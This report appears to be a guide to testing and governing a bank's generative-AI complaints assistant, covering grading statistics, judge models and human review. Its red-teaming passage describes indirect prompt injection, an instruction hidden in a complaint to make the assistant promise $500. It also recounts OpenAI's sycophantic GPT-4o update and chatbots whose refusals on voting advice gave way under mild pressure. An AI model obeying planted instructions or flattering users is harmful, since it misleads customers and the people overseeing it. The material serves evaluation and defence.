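Agreement between graders also needs to be measured, with a correction for chance. Suppose two graders mark 200 drafts, each finds 20 materially wrong, and they agree on only 12 of those. They agree on 184 drafts overall, or 92%, but that figure is high partly because most drafts pass. Two people who each failed one draft in ten at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible, which here gives (92 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or about 0.56. The graders do better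 than chance, but they disagree on 16 drafts, more than the 12 they both found wrong.

The usual remedy is to go through the disputed drafts together. One grader may have failed every letter that didn't mention the app, while the other passed those that still included the refund. The bank then rewrites that line of the guide, and the graders mark a new batch. NIST similarly suggests "measurement error models", which estimate the bias and variability in each measure, including human grading, and show whether it captures the intended quality. Agreement between graders is not enough, because two graders who learned the same outdated refund policy can agree and both be wrong. A language model used as a judge can grade far more drafts than people can, but it makes errors of its own.

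### Attacks and rewordings

NIST AI 700-2 distinguishes model testing, which uses prompts written in advance, from red teaming, in which human testers try to get past a system's safeguards. The bank's red team might paste in a letter about fraud, which the register excludes, to see whether the assistant answers it anyway. It might also try to extract another customer's details, or hide an instruction in a complaint to make the assistant confirm that the customer is owed $500. NIST calls this last attack indirect prompt injection because the attacker plants instructions in material that the system will later read.

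Red teaming produces a list of weaknesses, which the bank shouldn't read as an error rate. If six of 50 attacks succeed, the bank learns little about how many ordinary letters will go wrong, because the testers were looking for failures. The bank should repair each weakness and then have the testers try variations, since a repair may stop only the exact wording they used.

Ordinary customers vary their wording too, without meaning any harm. A tester can rewrite the late-fee complaint as two angry lines, as a page of apology, or in the English of someone who learned it recently. The right outcome is the same each time, so a version that gets no refund exposes a fault. NIST expects sensitivity to wording to widen the gap between test results and real use. (Whether some groups of customers get worse replies than others needs a separate test.)

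### How many cases and how many repeats

A generative model can answer the same letter well on Monday and badly on Tuesday, so testers often run each case several times. Whether that is worth the effort depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources. Some complaints are harder than others, so the result depends on which ones happen to be in the test (between-case variance). And for any one complaint, the result depends on the luck of that run (within-case variance). With *n* cases and *k* runs of each:

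Variance of the measured error rate = (between-case variance ÷ *n*) + (within-case variance ÷ *nk*)

Suppose the measured error rate is 10%, with a between-case variance of 0.04 and a within-case variance of 0.05. When each draft is either right or wrong, the two variances must add up to the error rate times one minus the error rate, which is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The bank can estimate the split by running every case twice. The within-case variance is half the share of cases in which the two runs disagree, so disagreement in 10% of cases gives 0.05.

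The standard error is the square root of the variance, and in about 95% of tests the true rate lies within two standard errors of the measured rate.

| Cases | Runs of each | Drafts to grade | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 2.1 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 points |

With 200 complaints run once each, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 14%. Running the same 200 complaints five times, for 1,000 drafts in total, narrows this range only a little, while running 1,000 different complaints once each narrows it to between 8% and 12%. Even with unlimited repeats, the standard error for 200 complaints would never fall below 1.4 percentage points, because repeats don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which complaints are in the test.

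New cases take longer to prepare than repeats, which slightly weakens the argument for them. If a case takes 50 minutes to write and each draft takes 10 minutes to grade, 200 hours is enough for either 200 cases run once or 150 cases run three times. The standard error is 2.1 points under the first plan and 1.9 under the second, so a few repeats are sensible when cases take a long time to write. Repeats are also the only way to find a complaint that the assistant gets wrong one time in five.

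Reworded versions of a test case are closer to repeats than to new cases. Miller, who works at Anthropic, gives the example of a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points for one set of results, while grouping the versions of each problem gave 1.62. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one that assumed independence. If the bank rewrites 200 complaints in five ways, it should group the versions of each complaint when it calculates its uncertainty.

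Miller advises testers against lowering the model's temperature to get steadier results, unless they want to study the model at that lower setting. Suppose the assistant mishandles a particular complaint in 30% of runs at its normal temperature. At temperature zero it might handle that complaint correctly every time, so the test would miss an error that customers will encounter.

These statistical methods are old, but people who test language models often leave them out. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software that applies them, points out that when one model is tested twice, its two scores can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

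### A pilot on 100 excerpts

*A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management* (Journal of Operational Risk) reports one of the few published tests of a governance procedure for generative AI in finance. It proposes six groups of controls and pilots them on 100 excerpts from public financial risk documents. The model's hallucination rate, how often it produced false or unsupported content, was 14.2% without the controls and 3.1% with them. A difference this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such tests.

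A fall that large is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If each excerpt counted as one case, the first rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 22% and the second from 1% to 8%. A rate of 14.2% can't come from counting 100 excerpts, so the pilot must have scored more than one result per excerpt, such as single statements or repeated runs. Errors within an excerpt tend to occur together, so the number of excerpts still limits the precision. The pilot also compares a whole package of controls with none, so it gives little help to a bank that can implement only two of the six groups and has to choose between them.

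The model was a fixed version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Fixing the version was sound because it ruled out changes by the supplier as an explanation, but models have since advanced several generations, so neither rate predicts how a current one would perform. A hallucination count also would not have caught the missing refund. The bank could test its own assistant using the same design, comparing the same cases with and without a control. The paper concludes that banks should move from back-testing outputs to continuous supervision, but the pilot doesn't establish that, because it tested one fixed model and did not track results over time.

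### Setting the release threshold

NIST suggests that organisations set minimum performance thresholds and use them in a "go/no-go" decision on release. The bank should write these thresholds down before anyone sees the results, because a team that has spent three months on the assistant will find reasons to accept a slightly worse result.

The bank could base the limit on its staff's error rate. Breeden argues that the standard should be to do as well as people in the same role, and says that call-centre staff give customers wrong information surprisingly often. If 4% of the staff letters that the bank mixed into the test were materially wrong, 4% is a defensible upper limit for the assistant's drafts. That limit is generous, though, because employees make different mistakes from one another, whereas the assistant may misread one policy in every letter that involves it.

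The threshold should apply to the plausible range of the error rate, not just to the measured rate. Suppose the bank tests the assistant on the sample it held back, and 2% of the drafts are materially wrong. If that is 20 drafts out of 1,000, the true rate is probably between 1.3% and 3.1%, and the assistant passes. If it is four out of 200, the true rate is probably between 0.8% and 5%, and the bank needs more cases before it can decide.

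Serious errors need their own limit. The bank might decide that no letter may misstate the deadline for going to the ombudsman, but if 300 test letters contain no such error, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Having software insert approved wording protects against this error better than a larger test would.

NIST also advises organisations to record which risks they can't measure, and why. For the complaints assistant, these would include the number of customers who will act on a wrong letter, which can't be measured because no customer has received one yet. The committee should see this record alongside the error rate. Otherwise, it may treat a passed test as evidence that customers won't be harmed.

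### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the update got through testing.

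Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard test sets, which generally gave good results. It also showed the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and they seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and released the update. Within two days it could see the sycophancy in use. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday.

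The A/B test may have helped so little because OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on the same user ratings that the update was trained on. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this helped weaken the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. A model that learns to please users will do well on a test that measures whether they were pleased. The bank would repeat the mistake if it chose the assistant's instructions by customer satisfaction scores and then used those scores to test it, since a warm letter that promises too much may well score higher than a correct refusal.

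OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and nobody outside the company could rerun the tests. But the account reflects badly on OpenAI's own judgement, which makes it more believable. The company has since said it will block a release over behaviour problems even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. A comparable rule at the bank would let any grader who thinks something is wrong delay the release until a colleague has looked into it. A few of these delays would prove unnecessary, but they would last only days.

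### Chatbots and voting in 2026

A test can also go wrong by examining something other than what people use. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots and AI search tools with voters' questions for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) reported the October results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9% were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. A scoring guide for material errors would produce the second figure, which is less than half the first. Results also varied widely between tools, with Claude wrong or outdated about one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten.

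Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the research had used its API, the interface for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable. A similar dispute followed a January 2024 test in which about 50 experts put election questions to five models through developer interfaces. The Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024) acknowledged that these interfaces do not always give the same answers as the public chatbots. According to Quartz, Meta complained that the study "analyzed the wrong Meta product".

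Neither side's statement settles the 2026 case. Two sets of answers can have similar overall error rates and still differ on the questions that trigger a safeguard. A better check would be to put the same questions through both interfaces on the same day and compare the answers one by one. Miller recommends this pairing whenever two systems answer the same questions, because it removes much of the noise caused by differences in question difficulty.

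The bank can avoid the argument by testing the assistant through the screen its staff will use, with the same instructions, customer records and filters. Breeden insists that testers run a system exactly as consumers will use it. He warns, for example, against making a model write out its reasoning only during tests, because that changes its answers.

McQue also described NPR's own test, which was closer to red teaming. Reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, often including a remark that the user was in a hurry, four gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative voter. OpenAI replied that the experiment was designed to elicit that response and did not represent normal use, and Anthropic said that requests for voting advice appeared in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude.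 Those are fair objections to treating the result as a rate, but the safeguard still gave way to a mild excuse that a real voter might easily offer.

### What grading can't settle

All of this assumes that a bank can define a good output, and Relins and Birks doubt that anyone can for open-ended work. They argue that accuracy is difficult to measure and that no test set is sure to include every possible harm, because the harms have no fixed list. Behaviour that is harmless in one setting may also be harmful in another, and people disagree about what counts as harm, for instance whether a description of a suspect is biased. They cite a 2024 statement by the UK's AI Safety Institute that evaluations could not yet give confident assurance that a system is safe.

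The sycophantic update supports Relins and Birks on the first point, since OpenAI had many tests but lacked the one it needed. A larger sample wouldn't have helped. But they also describe evaluation methods for specific policing tasks as "a concrete and achievable standard". The same should hold for a bank, because a narrower use leaves less room for dispute about what counts as a correct output. Breeden similarly distinguishes general chatbots from retrieval-augmented generation systems, which look up passages in an approved set of documents and answer from them. He thinks traditional validation fits these systems better because validators can check an answer against the passage.

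*Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management*, a paper in the Journal of Risk Model Validation, describes a still narrower case, the validation of a language model that reduces the number of alerts in sanctions screening. In this screening, banks check names against lists of people and firms they are barred from dealing with. Most alerts are false, and an investigator can usually establish whether the customer is the person on the list. A tester can therefore count the model's errors, as with the bank's date reader.

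For uses without such answers, the paper proposes measuring how much the output changes when the prompt changes, how stable it is, and how closely it matches human judgement. The first two are easy to measure, but an assistant that leaves the refund out of every letter, however the customer words the complaint, would score perfectly on both. Only the comparison with human judgement could reveal the omission, and that requires people who agree on what a good letter is.

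The bank can therefore use the graders' agreement to judge whether a use is narrow enough to test. Complaint handlers who disagree on 16 of 200 drafts will probably disagree on fewer once the guide covers how to treat a missing refund. Suppose the bank also wants the assistant to write a monthly analysis for its directors of why complaints are rising. One expert may fail a draft for blaming the app more than branch closures, while another may think the emphasis is right. If they still disagree after two revisions of the guide, an error rate for that use would mostly reflect who graded the drafts. The bank could still test parts of the job, such as whether the figures match the complaints database, and leave the explanation to a person.

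## Automated checks on outputs

A test before release gives the bank an error rate, but it doesn't identify which of this month's 10,000 drafts are wrong. People can't grade all of them as carefully as they graded the test cases, so the bank has software check every draft first. Its pipeline has four stages: fixed rules, classifiers, a comparison of each claim with the source documents, and a judge model (a language model that grades another model's output). The draft about the $35 late fee, which gives the right dates and amounts but omits the refund, goes through all four stages.

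### One draft through four checks

The fixed rules take the draft and the customer's record and return a pass or a named failure. One rule might require any account number in the letter to match the record, and another might ban the word "guarantee". *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a fuller version, in which software extracts the values from a text, looks for exact or near matches in the source and checks the arithmetic. The late-fee draft passes because 3 March, 4 March and $35 all match the record. Rules cost little to run and give the same result every time, but they cover only what someone thought to specify. For example, a ban on "guarantee" blocks "we cannot guarantee a refund" but allows "you will certainly get your money back".

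A classifier takes in the text and returns a probability that it contains, say, abuse or private information, and the bank chooses the threshold for a flag. The classifier is a predictive model, so the bank can validate it on labelled letters, much as it validates the default score. The late-fee draft passes again, since it is polite and mentions nobody else. Classifiers tend to go wrong where context matters. One may flag a reply as abusive because it quotes the insult a customer is complaining about. It may also pass a letter that gives a customer's new address to the former partner who shares her account, because the address itself looks harmless.

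The third check searches the source documents for support for each claim in the draft. *GSAR* (2026) describes several such tools. Some return one verdict on the whole text, while RAGAS splits an answer into separate statements and reports the share that the sources support. The late-fee draft scores 100%, because everything in it is true. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) points out that a score based only on the claims a text makes rewards saying less. It proposes also measuring coverage against a complete list of what the text should contain. For the bank, that list would set out the remedies its policy provides in each situation.

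This kind of check also raises many false alarms. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, audited all 606 flags that one such checker raised on AI answers about heart disease. Of these, 284 were genuine errors in the answers, 235 were the checker's mistakes, and the rest reflected differences between sources or editions of a guideline. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the genuine errors, and three runs combined caught 71% to 80%. The checker used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, so a current one may do better. But a bank that keeps last year's fee policy in the same folder as this year's will have the problem of conflicting editions whatever model it uses.

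The judge model receives the draft, the complaint, the relevant records and the scoring guide, and returns a pass or fail for each line of the guide with a short reason. This stage is the most likely to catch the missing refund, because the guide includes a line on whether the reply offers every remedy the policy provides. To apply that line, the model needs the policy and the log showing that the app was down.

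Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, show that a judge's verdict can change when it sees the passages an assistant retrieved. In their example, an assistant answered that the cost of adding a second floor to a house could not be determined from its retrieved passages. A judge given only this answer found nothing wrong in three runs. When given the passages as well, the same judge flagged the answer because one passage gave a price per square foot.

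Kumar and colleagues, who work at the company Hosho, compared three judges whose prices differed at least tenfold. On one data set, all three had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where 50% is chance) of at most 59% without the source and at least 77% with it. Part of the source may be enough. On one task, the most relevant 11% preserved 98% of the errors found. The bank could therefore supply the section on late fees instead of the whole policy manual. It should be more careful about supplying an example of a correct letter, because when the judges graded news summaries, adding a correct summary next to the article removed most of the precision (the share of flags that are right) gained from the article.

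### Blocking, rewriting or releasing a draft

After the checks, the bank can block a draft, have the assistant regenerate it, send it to a person or release it. Staff send every letter, so releasing a draft means passing it to a complaint handler without a warning. Blocking suits failures that are serious and easy to recognise, such as including another customer's account number. If the judge's verdict is doubtful, it is better to send the draft to a person.

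Regenerating a draft takes almost no effort, but it can make the draft worse. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its work on an instruction-following test. The initial work met 84% of the requirements. Revision lowered this to 70% when the feedback came from a judge that had not received the instructions, but raised it to 87% when the model was simply told to revise, and to 90% when it was given an exact list of the failures. Masimov and colleagues' pipeline reduced errors overall, to 1.7% in final answers, but its correction step introduced 35% of the remaining errors.

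Repeated attempts also give a wrong draft more chances to get through. Suppose the assistant misreads the refund policy in every draft reply to a complaint, and each draft has an independent 20% chance of passing the checks. With up to three attempts, the chance that one passes is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The bank could allow one regeneration, tell the assistant specifically what failed, and send the case to a person if the second draft also fails. It should still count the first draft as flagged, or its records will understate how often the assistant makes mistakes.

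### How many flags are right

Suppose the four checks together have a sensitivity of 80%, meaning they flag 80% of the materially wrong drafts, and a specificity of 95%, meaning they pass 95% of the good ones. In a month with 200 wrong drafts, the results are:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materially wrong | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Good | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

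Only 160 of the 650 flags, about a quarter, are correct. Good drafts outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so a 5% false alarm rate produces 490 false flags. Catching every wrong draft would raise the share of correct flags only to 29%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 62%. A pass is more often correct than a flag, since only 0.4% of passed drafts are wrong, compared with 2% of all drafts.

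Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such a check. This one gives the right verdict on 94.7% of drafts, but a check that passed every draft would be right on 98%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about judges that accept most answers when most answers are correct.

If the bank reported its flag rate of 6.5% as the error rate, it would overstate the problem more than threefold. The flag rate combines correct flags with false alarms:

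Flag rate = (sensitivity × error rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − error rate)

Solving for the error rate gives:

Error rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the bank this is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 ÷ 0.75, or 2%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978). Papers on judge models often define sensitivity and specificity in terms of correct answers instead of errors, which swaps their meanings, so anyone copying a published figure should check which definition it uses.

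### How closely judge models agree with experts

Strong AI judges can agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas on six qualities. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.43. Soundness was the only quality on which Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another, and it is probably the quality closest to what the bank cares about.

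*LexRubric* (2026) is closer to the bank's task, because its judge marked legal answers against specific criteria. On 50 cases, the judge agreed with three legal experts 79% of the time, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.59. The bank's two human graders reached about the same level before they revised their guide.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges and warn that raw agreement overstates how reliable they are. On one widely used benchmark, judges had about 85% agreement but a kappa of only 0.48. Correcting for chance can't explain a gap that large, because 85% agreement with three equally common verdicts would give a kappa of about 0.78. The two figures seem to cover different cases, since the 85% excludes the pairs that people called a tie and the kappa apparently includes them. A more useful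 finding for the bank is that judges moved by up to 14 places in the ranking from one benchmark to another. A judge's record elsewhere is therefore a poor guide to how it will grade complaint letters.

Agreement between judges is even weaker evidence. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the parts of a scoring guide on which five judges disagreed most. On one of three data sets, the judges then agreed with one another more, but their agreement with experts didn't detectably change. On the other two, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the targets set in advance. The bank's graders should therefore approve any rewording of the guide and compare the scores judges give under it with their own marks.

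### Length, formatting and family

Studies disagree on whether judges still prefer longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the verdict. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) expanded answers to nearly three times their length without improving them, then had five judges compare the versions. Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer version 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, and two Gemini models also favored the longer one. GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version.

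All five models were also among the 21 that Norman and colleagues tested, so the disagreement comes from the method. In ordinary pairs of answers, differences in quality may hide a preference for longer answers that appears when the content is held constant. Soumik's comparison used only 50 pairs, and newer models may behave differently. The bank can run the same experiment by padding some of its wrong drafts with apologies and checking whether the judge starts to pass them.

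Soumik found that four of the five judges strongly favoured text with headings and bullet points over the same content in plain prose, while two human annotators only slightly favoured the formatted version. This preference matters less for letters that all follow one template.

Models used as judges also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from clinicians and then rank all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. Showing the models' names weakened this bias slightly, so hiding them does not solve the problem.

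Precise criteria don't remove self-preference bias either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used yes-or-no criteria that software could verify, so they could tell when a judge model was wrong. Some judges were more than 50% more likely to mark a failed criterion as met when the output was their own, and there was a similar bias towards models of the same family. The size of the bias varied greatly, and on medical conversations two Llama models rated their own outputs more harshly than those of other models. A majority vote among judges from five families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

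### Errors that the judge and the assistant share

These results are a reason to choose a judge from a different supplier than the assistant's, but models from different suppliers also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas chance alone would have produced a match a third of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common. If the assistant's draft wrongly says that a bank may keep a late fee whatever caused the delay, and the judge makes the same mistake, the judge will pass the draft.

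A second judge helps less than its own accuracy suggests. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested a cheap judge called Jev, a model that picks from a fixed set of answers and writes no text. When Jev made its most confident errors, language models used as judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model added at most 2.7 percentage points of accuracy over the best single judge, but it saved money because the language models cost at least 16 times as much as Jev.

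Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept something false. If the first misses a share *p* of false items, the second a share *q*, and their misses have correlation *r*:

Share both miss = *pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

Suppose the bank uses two judges, each of which misses 20% of the 200 wrong drafts. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same draft only eight times. In one set of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, which read models' internal activity while they assessed simple factual claims, the correlation between models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. With those correlations, both judges would miss about 20 drafts if they came from the same family and about 16 if they came from different ones. Choosing a judge from another family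 would therefore catch only about three more wrong drafts a month, so a more accurate second judge may help more than a more distantly related one. Flagging every draft that either judge rejects would also add false alarms.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a test that needs no human grades. The bank can ask a judge whether a letter offers every remedy in the policy and, separately, whether the letter leaves any out. A judge that answers yes to both is wrong at least once. The test can't detect a judge that misreads the policy the same way both times.

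### Measuring the checks on the bank's own drafts

The correction formula needs accurate figures for sensitivity and specificity, and both can change without any action by the bank. Norman and colleagues note that suppliers sometimes update hosted models without notice. Suppose an update to the judge lowers specificity from 95% to 93%. The flag rate rises to about 8.5%, and the formula with the old figures gives an error rate of 4.6%, although the drafts are no worse. If sensitivity falls from 80% to 60% instead, the formula gives an error rate of 1.5%. The assistant appears to have improved, but the number of wrong drafts that pass has doubled from 40 to 80.

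The judge's sensitivity can also change when only the assistant is updated. If an update leads to fewer wrong dates and more missing refunds, the remaining errors are harder to catch. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating each pairing of model and judge against known answers. For the bank, this means having people grade both passed and flagged drafts, and doing so again whenever the assistant, the judge or the policy changes.

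Sensitivity takes the most work to measure, because wrong drafts are rare. A random sample of 1,000 drafts contains about 20 wrong ones, and if the checks flag 16 of them, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The bank can add wrong drafts from earlier tests, but it should be wary of relying on errors that customers or staff reported, since those may be easier to notice.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the uncertainty of the corrected rate. In the bank's terms, with *f* for the flag rate, *e* for the error rate, *Se* and *Sp* for sensitivity and specificity, *n* for the number of drafts checked, and *w* and *g* for the numbers of wrong and good drafts that people graded:

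Variance = [*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *e*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*w* + (1 − *e*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*g*] ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

If staff grade 1,000 random drafts and find 20 wrong, the standard error of the corrected rate is about 1 percentage point, so the true rate could be roughly 0% to 4%. Most of that uncertainty comes from specificity, and running the checks on more drafts wouldn't reduce it. The 1,000 human grades alone give a range of 1.3% to 3.1%, the same as in the release test. The corrected rate would be more precise than the human grades alone only if the checks had a specificity above 99%. Lee and colleagues similarly found that human grades alone were more precise than any of the seven judges they tested on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbots. On an easier benchmark, one judge did better than human grades alone.

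Prediction-powered inference combines both kinds of evidence. It starts from the checks' flag rate across all drafts, then adjusts it by the average difference between the human grades and the checks' verdicts on the graded sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines a version that gives weak judges less weight and uses only the human grades if a judge is useless. In this version, the bank's checks would get about a quarter of full weight. The standard error would fall from 0.44 points to about 0.40, roughly the same reduction as the bank would get by grading another 200 drafts.

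This version needs graded drafts from the current assistant. The older correction lets the bank reuse its estimates of sensitivity and specificity as long as they remain accurate, even if the error rate changes. This makes it better suited to the months between rounds of grading.

### How this differs from monitoring a score

The bank's automated checks on its loan-default scores focus on inputs and totals. Software rejects an application with a negative income, and analysts compare this year's applicants with the borrowers whose data was used to build the score. The bank can't check whether an individual score is right when it is issued, but it can check the assistant's late-fee draft against the policy, the payment record and the log of app failures, because these exist before the draft is written.

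Totals and inputs still matter for the complaints assistant. A jump in flags on one type of complaint may mean that the bank changed its policy and nobody updated the assistant's documents. A rise in letters in a language the bank never tested deserves attention before any draft fails.

The bank also has to govern the checks themselves as models, each with an owner, a register entry and its own validation. SR 26-2 covers the classifier but excludes generative models, so it doesn't cover the judge, which is harder to validate.

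## Human review of outputs

The bank's automated checks flag 650 of the month's 10,000 drafts, and a complaint handler then decides what to do with each flagged draft. Governance documents call this human-in-the-loop, which means a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. With a human-on-the-loop, the person monitors a running system and can intervene. Either arrangement protects customers only if the person notices the system's errors.

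### Reviewing a score and reviewing a finished letter

A loan officer can use an applicant's default score of 0.04 without recomputing it, because she knows from validation how often such scores are wrong. She may also have information the model lacks, such as that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month. Relins and Birks describe this as a division of labour in which the model performs one technical task and the person adds context, allows for the model's known weaknesses and takes responsibility for the decision.

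The complaint handler who opens the draft about the $35 late fee has a different job. The assistant has already read the agreement and the payment record, picked out the facts that seemed relevant and reached a conclusion, which is the work she would otherwise have done herself. Relins and Birks think that human review of such work, as governance frameworks now describe it, is incoherent. Their argument goes like this:

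1. The system does the analysis that the reviewer would otherwise have done.
2. To find an error in that analysis, the reviewer must either know the correct one already or work it out independently.
3. If she already knows it, the system's contribution is redundant.
4. If she works it out, she has repeated the task that the system was meant to take off her hands.
5. An organisation can therefore gain the promised time only to the extent that it relaxes the review.

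When a handler answers complaint letters, the assistant can save her time even if she decides the outcome herself. An experienced handler may know within seconds that an app failure means a refund, and the assistant still saves her the typing. Suppose a complaint takes her six minutes to think through and six to answer. If she settles the outcome herself and then spends two minutes comparing the draft with it, she needs eight minutes instead of twelve. If she only reads the draft, she needs two, but she has no conclusion of her own to compare it with. Careful review therefore takes six minutes longer than careless review, but still a third less time than working without the assistant.

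The argument is much stronger for the monthly analysis of why complaints are rising. Nearly all the effort in that task goes into reaching the conclusion rather than writing it down. A director who doubts the explanation would have to go back to the complaints to check it.

### Errors that are cheap to find

Many errors are also much easier to find than Relins and Birks's argument allows. A lawyer might need a day to find five cases that support an argument, but anyone can find out in a few minutes whether five cited cases exist. A programmer can run a program without being able to write it. How much of the task a reviewer has to repeat depends on the error:

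| Error in a draft reply | Quickest way to find it | How much of the task this repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Cites a clause that doesn't exist | Search the agreement | None |
| Gives the wrong payment date | Look at the account record | Very little |
| Cites a real clause that says something else | Read the clause | A little |
| Leaves out a refund the customer is due | Check the log of app failures and the refund policy | Most of the reasoning |
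| Treats a serious complaint as a trivial one | Read the complaint and form a view | All of the reasoning |

Quick checks can give false comfort because they find only the errors in the upper rows. Rein found that programs that pass their tests are often still unfit for use. A Delaware lawsuit, *Leiske v. Kidd*, shows the same problem with citations. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa (2026) recounts that the defendants told the court in January that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief without verifying its citations, and filed a correction. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of what the cases had decided.

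The time a reviewer spends correcting a draft also reduces the saving. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers built a tool that compares AI-drafted replies with real ones, and concluded that editing a draft may take physicians longer than writing the reply themselves. Because the tool compares texts, it provides better evidence of how much editing a draft needs than of how long the editing takes. A bank that wants to claim a saving should therefore time its handlers with and without the assistant, on the same kinds of complaint.

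### How often reviewers miss errors

People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the experiment closest to the bank's situation. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one dealt with all four. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

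Every physician in that study worked from drafts, so the study doesn't show how many mistakes they would have made on their own. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial that had a comparison group. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three faulty cases, it averaged about 28 points per faulty case.

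All 44 participants in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. This is discouraging for a bank that relies on an e-learning course to keep its reviewers alert. However, the trial doesn't show that faulty advice is worse than no advice, because the comparison group received sound advice.

An older kind of system, which gives people a score rather than an analysis, produces the same effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. For each image, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from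 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

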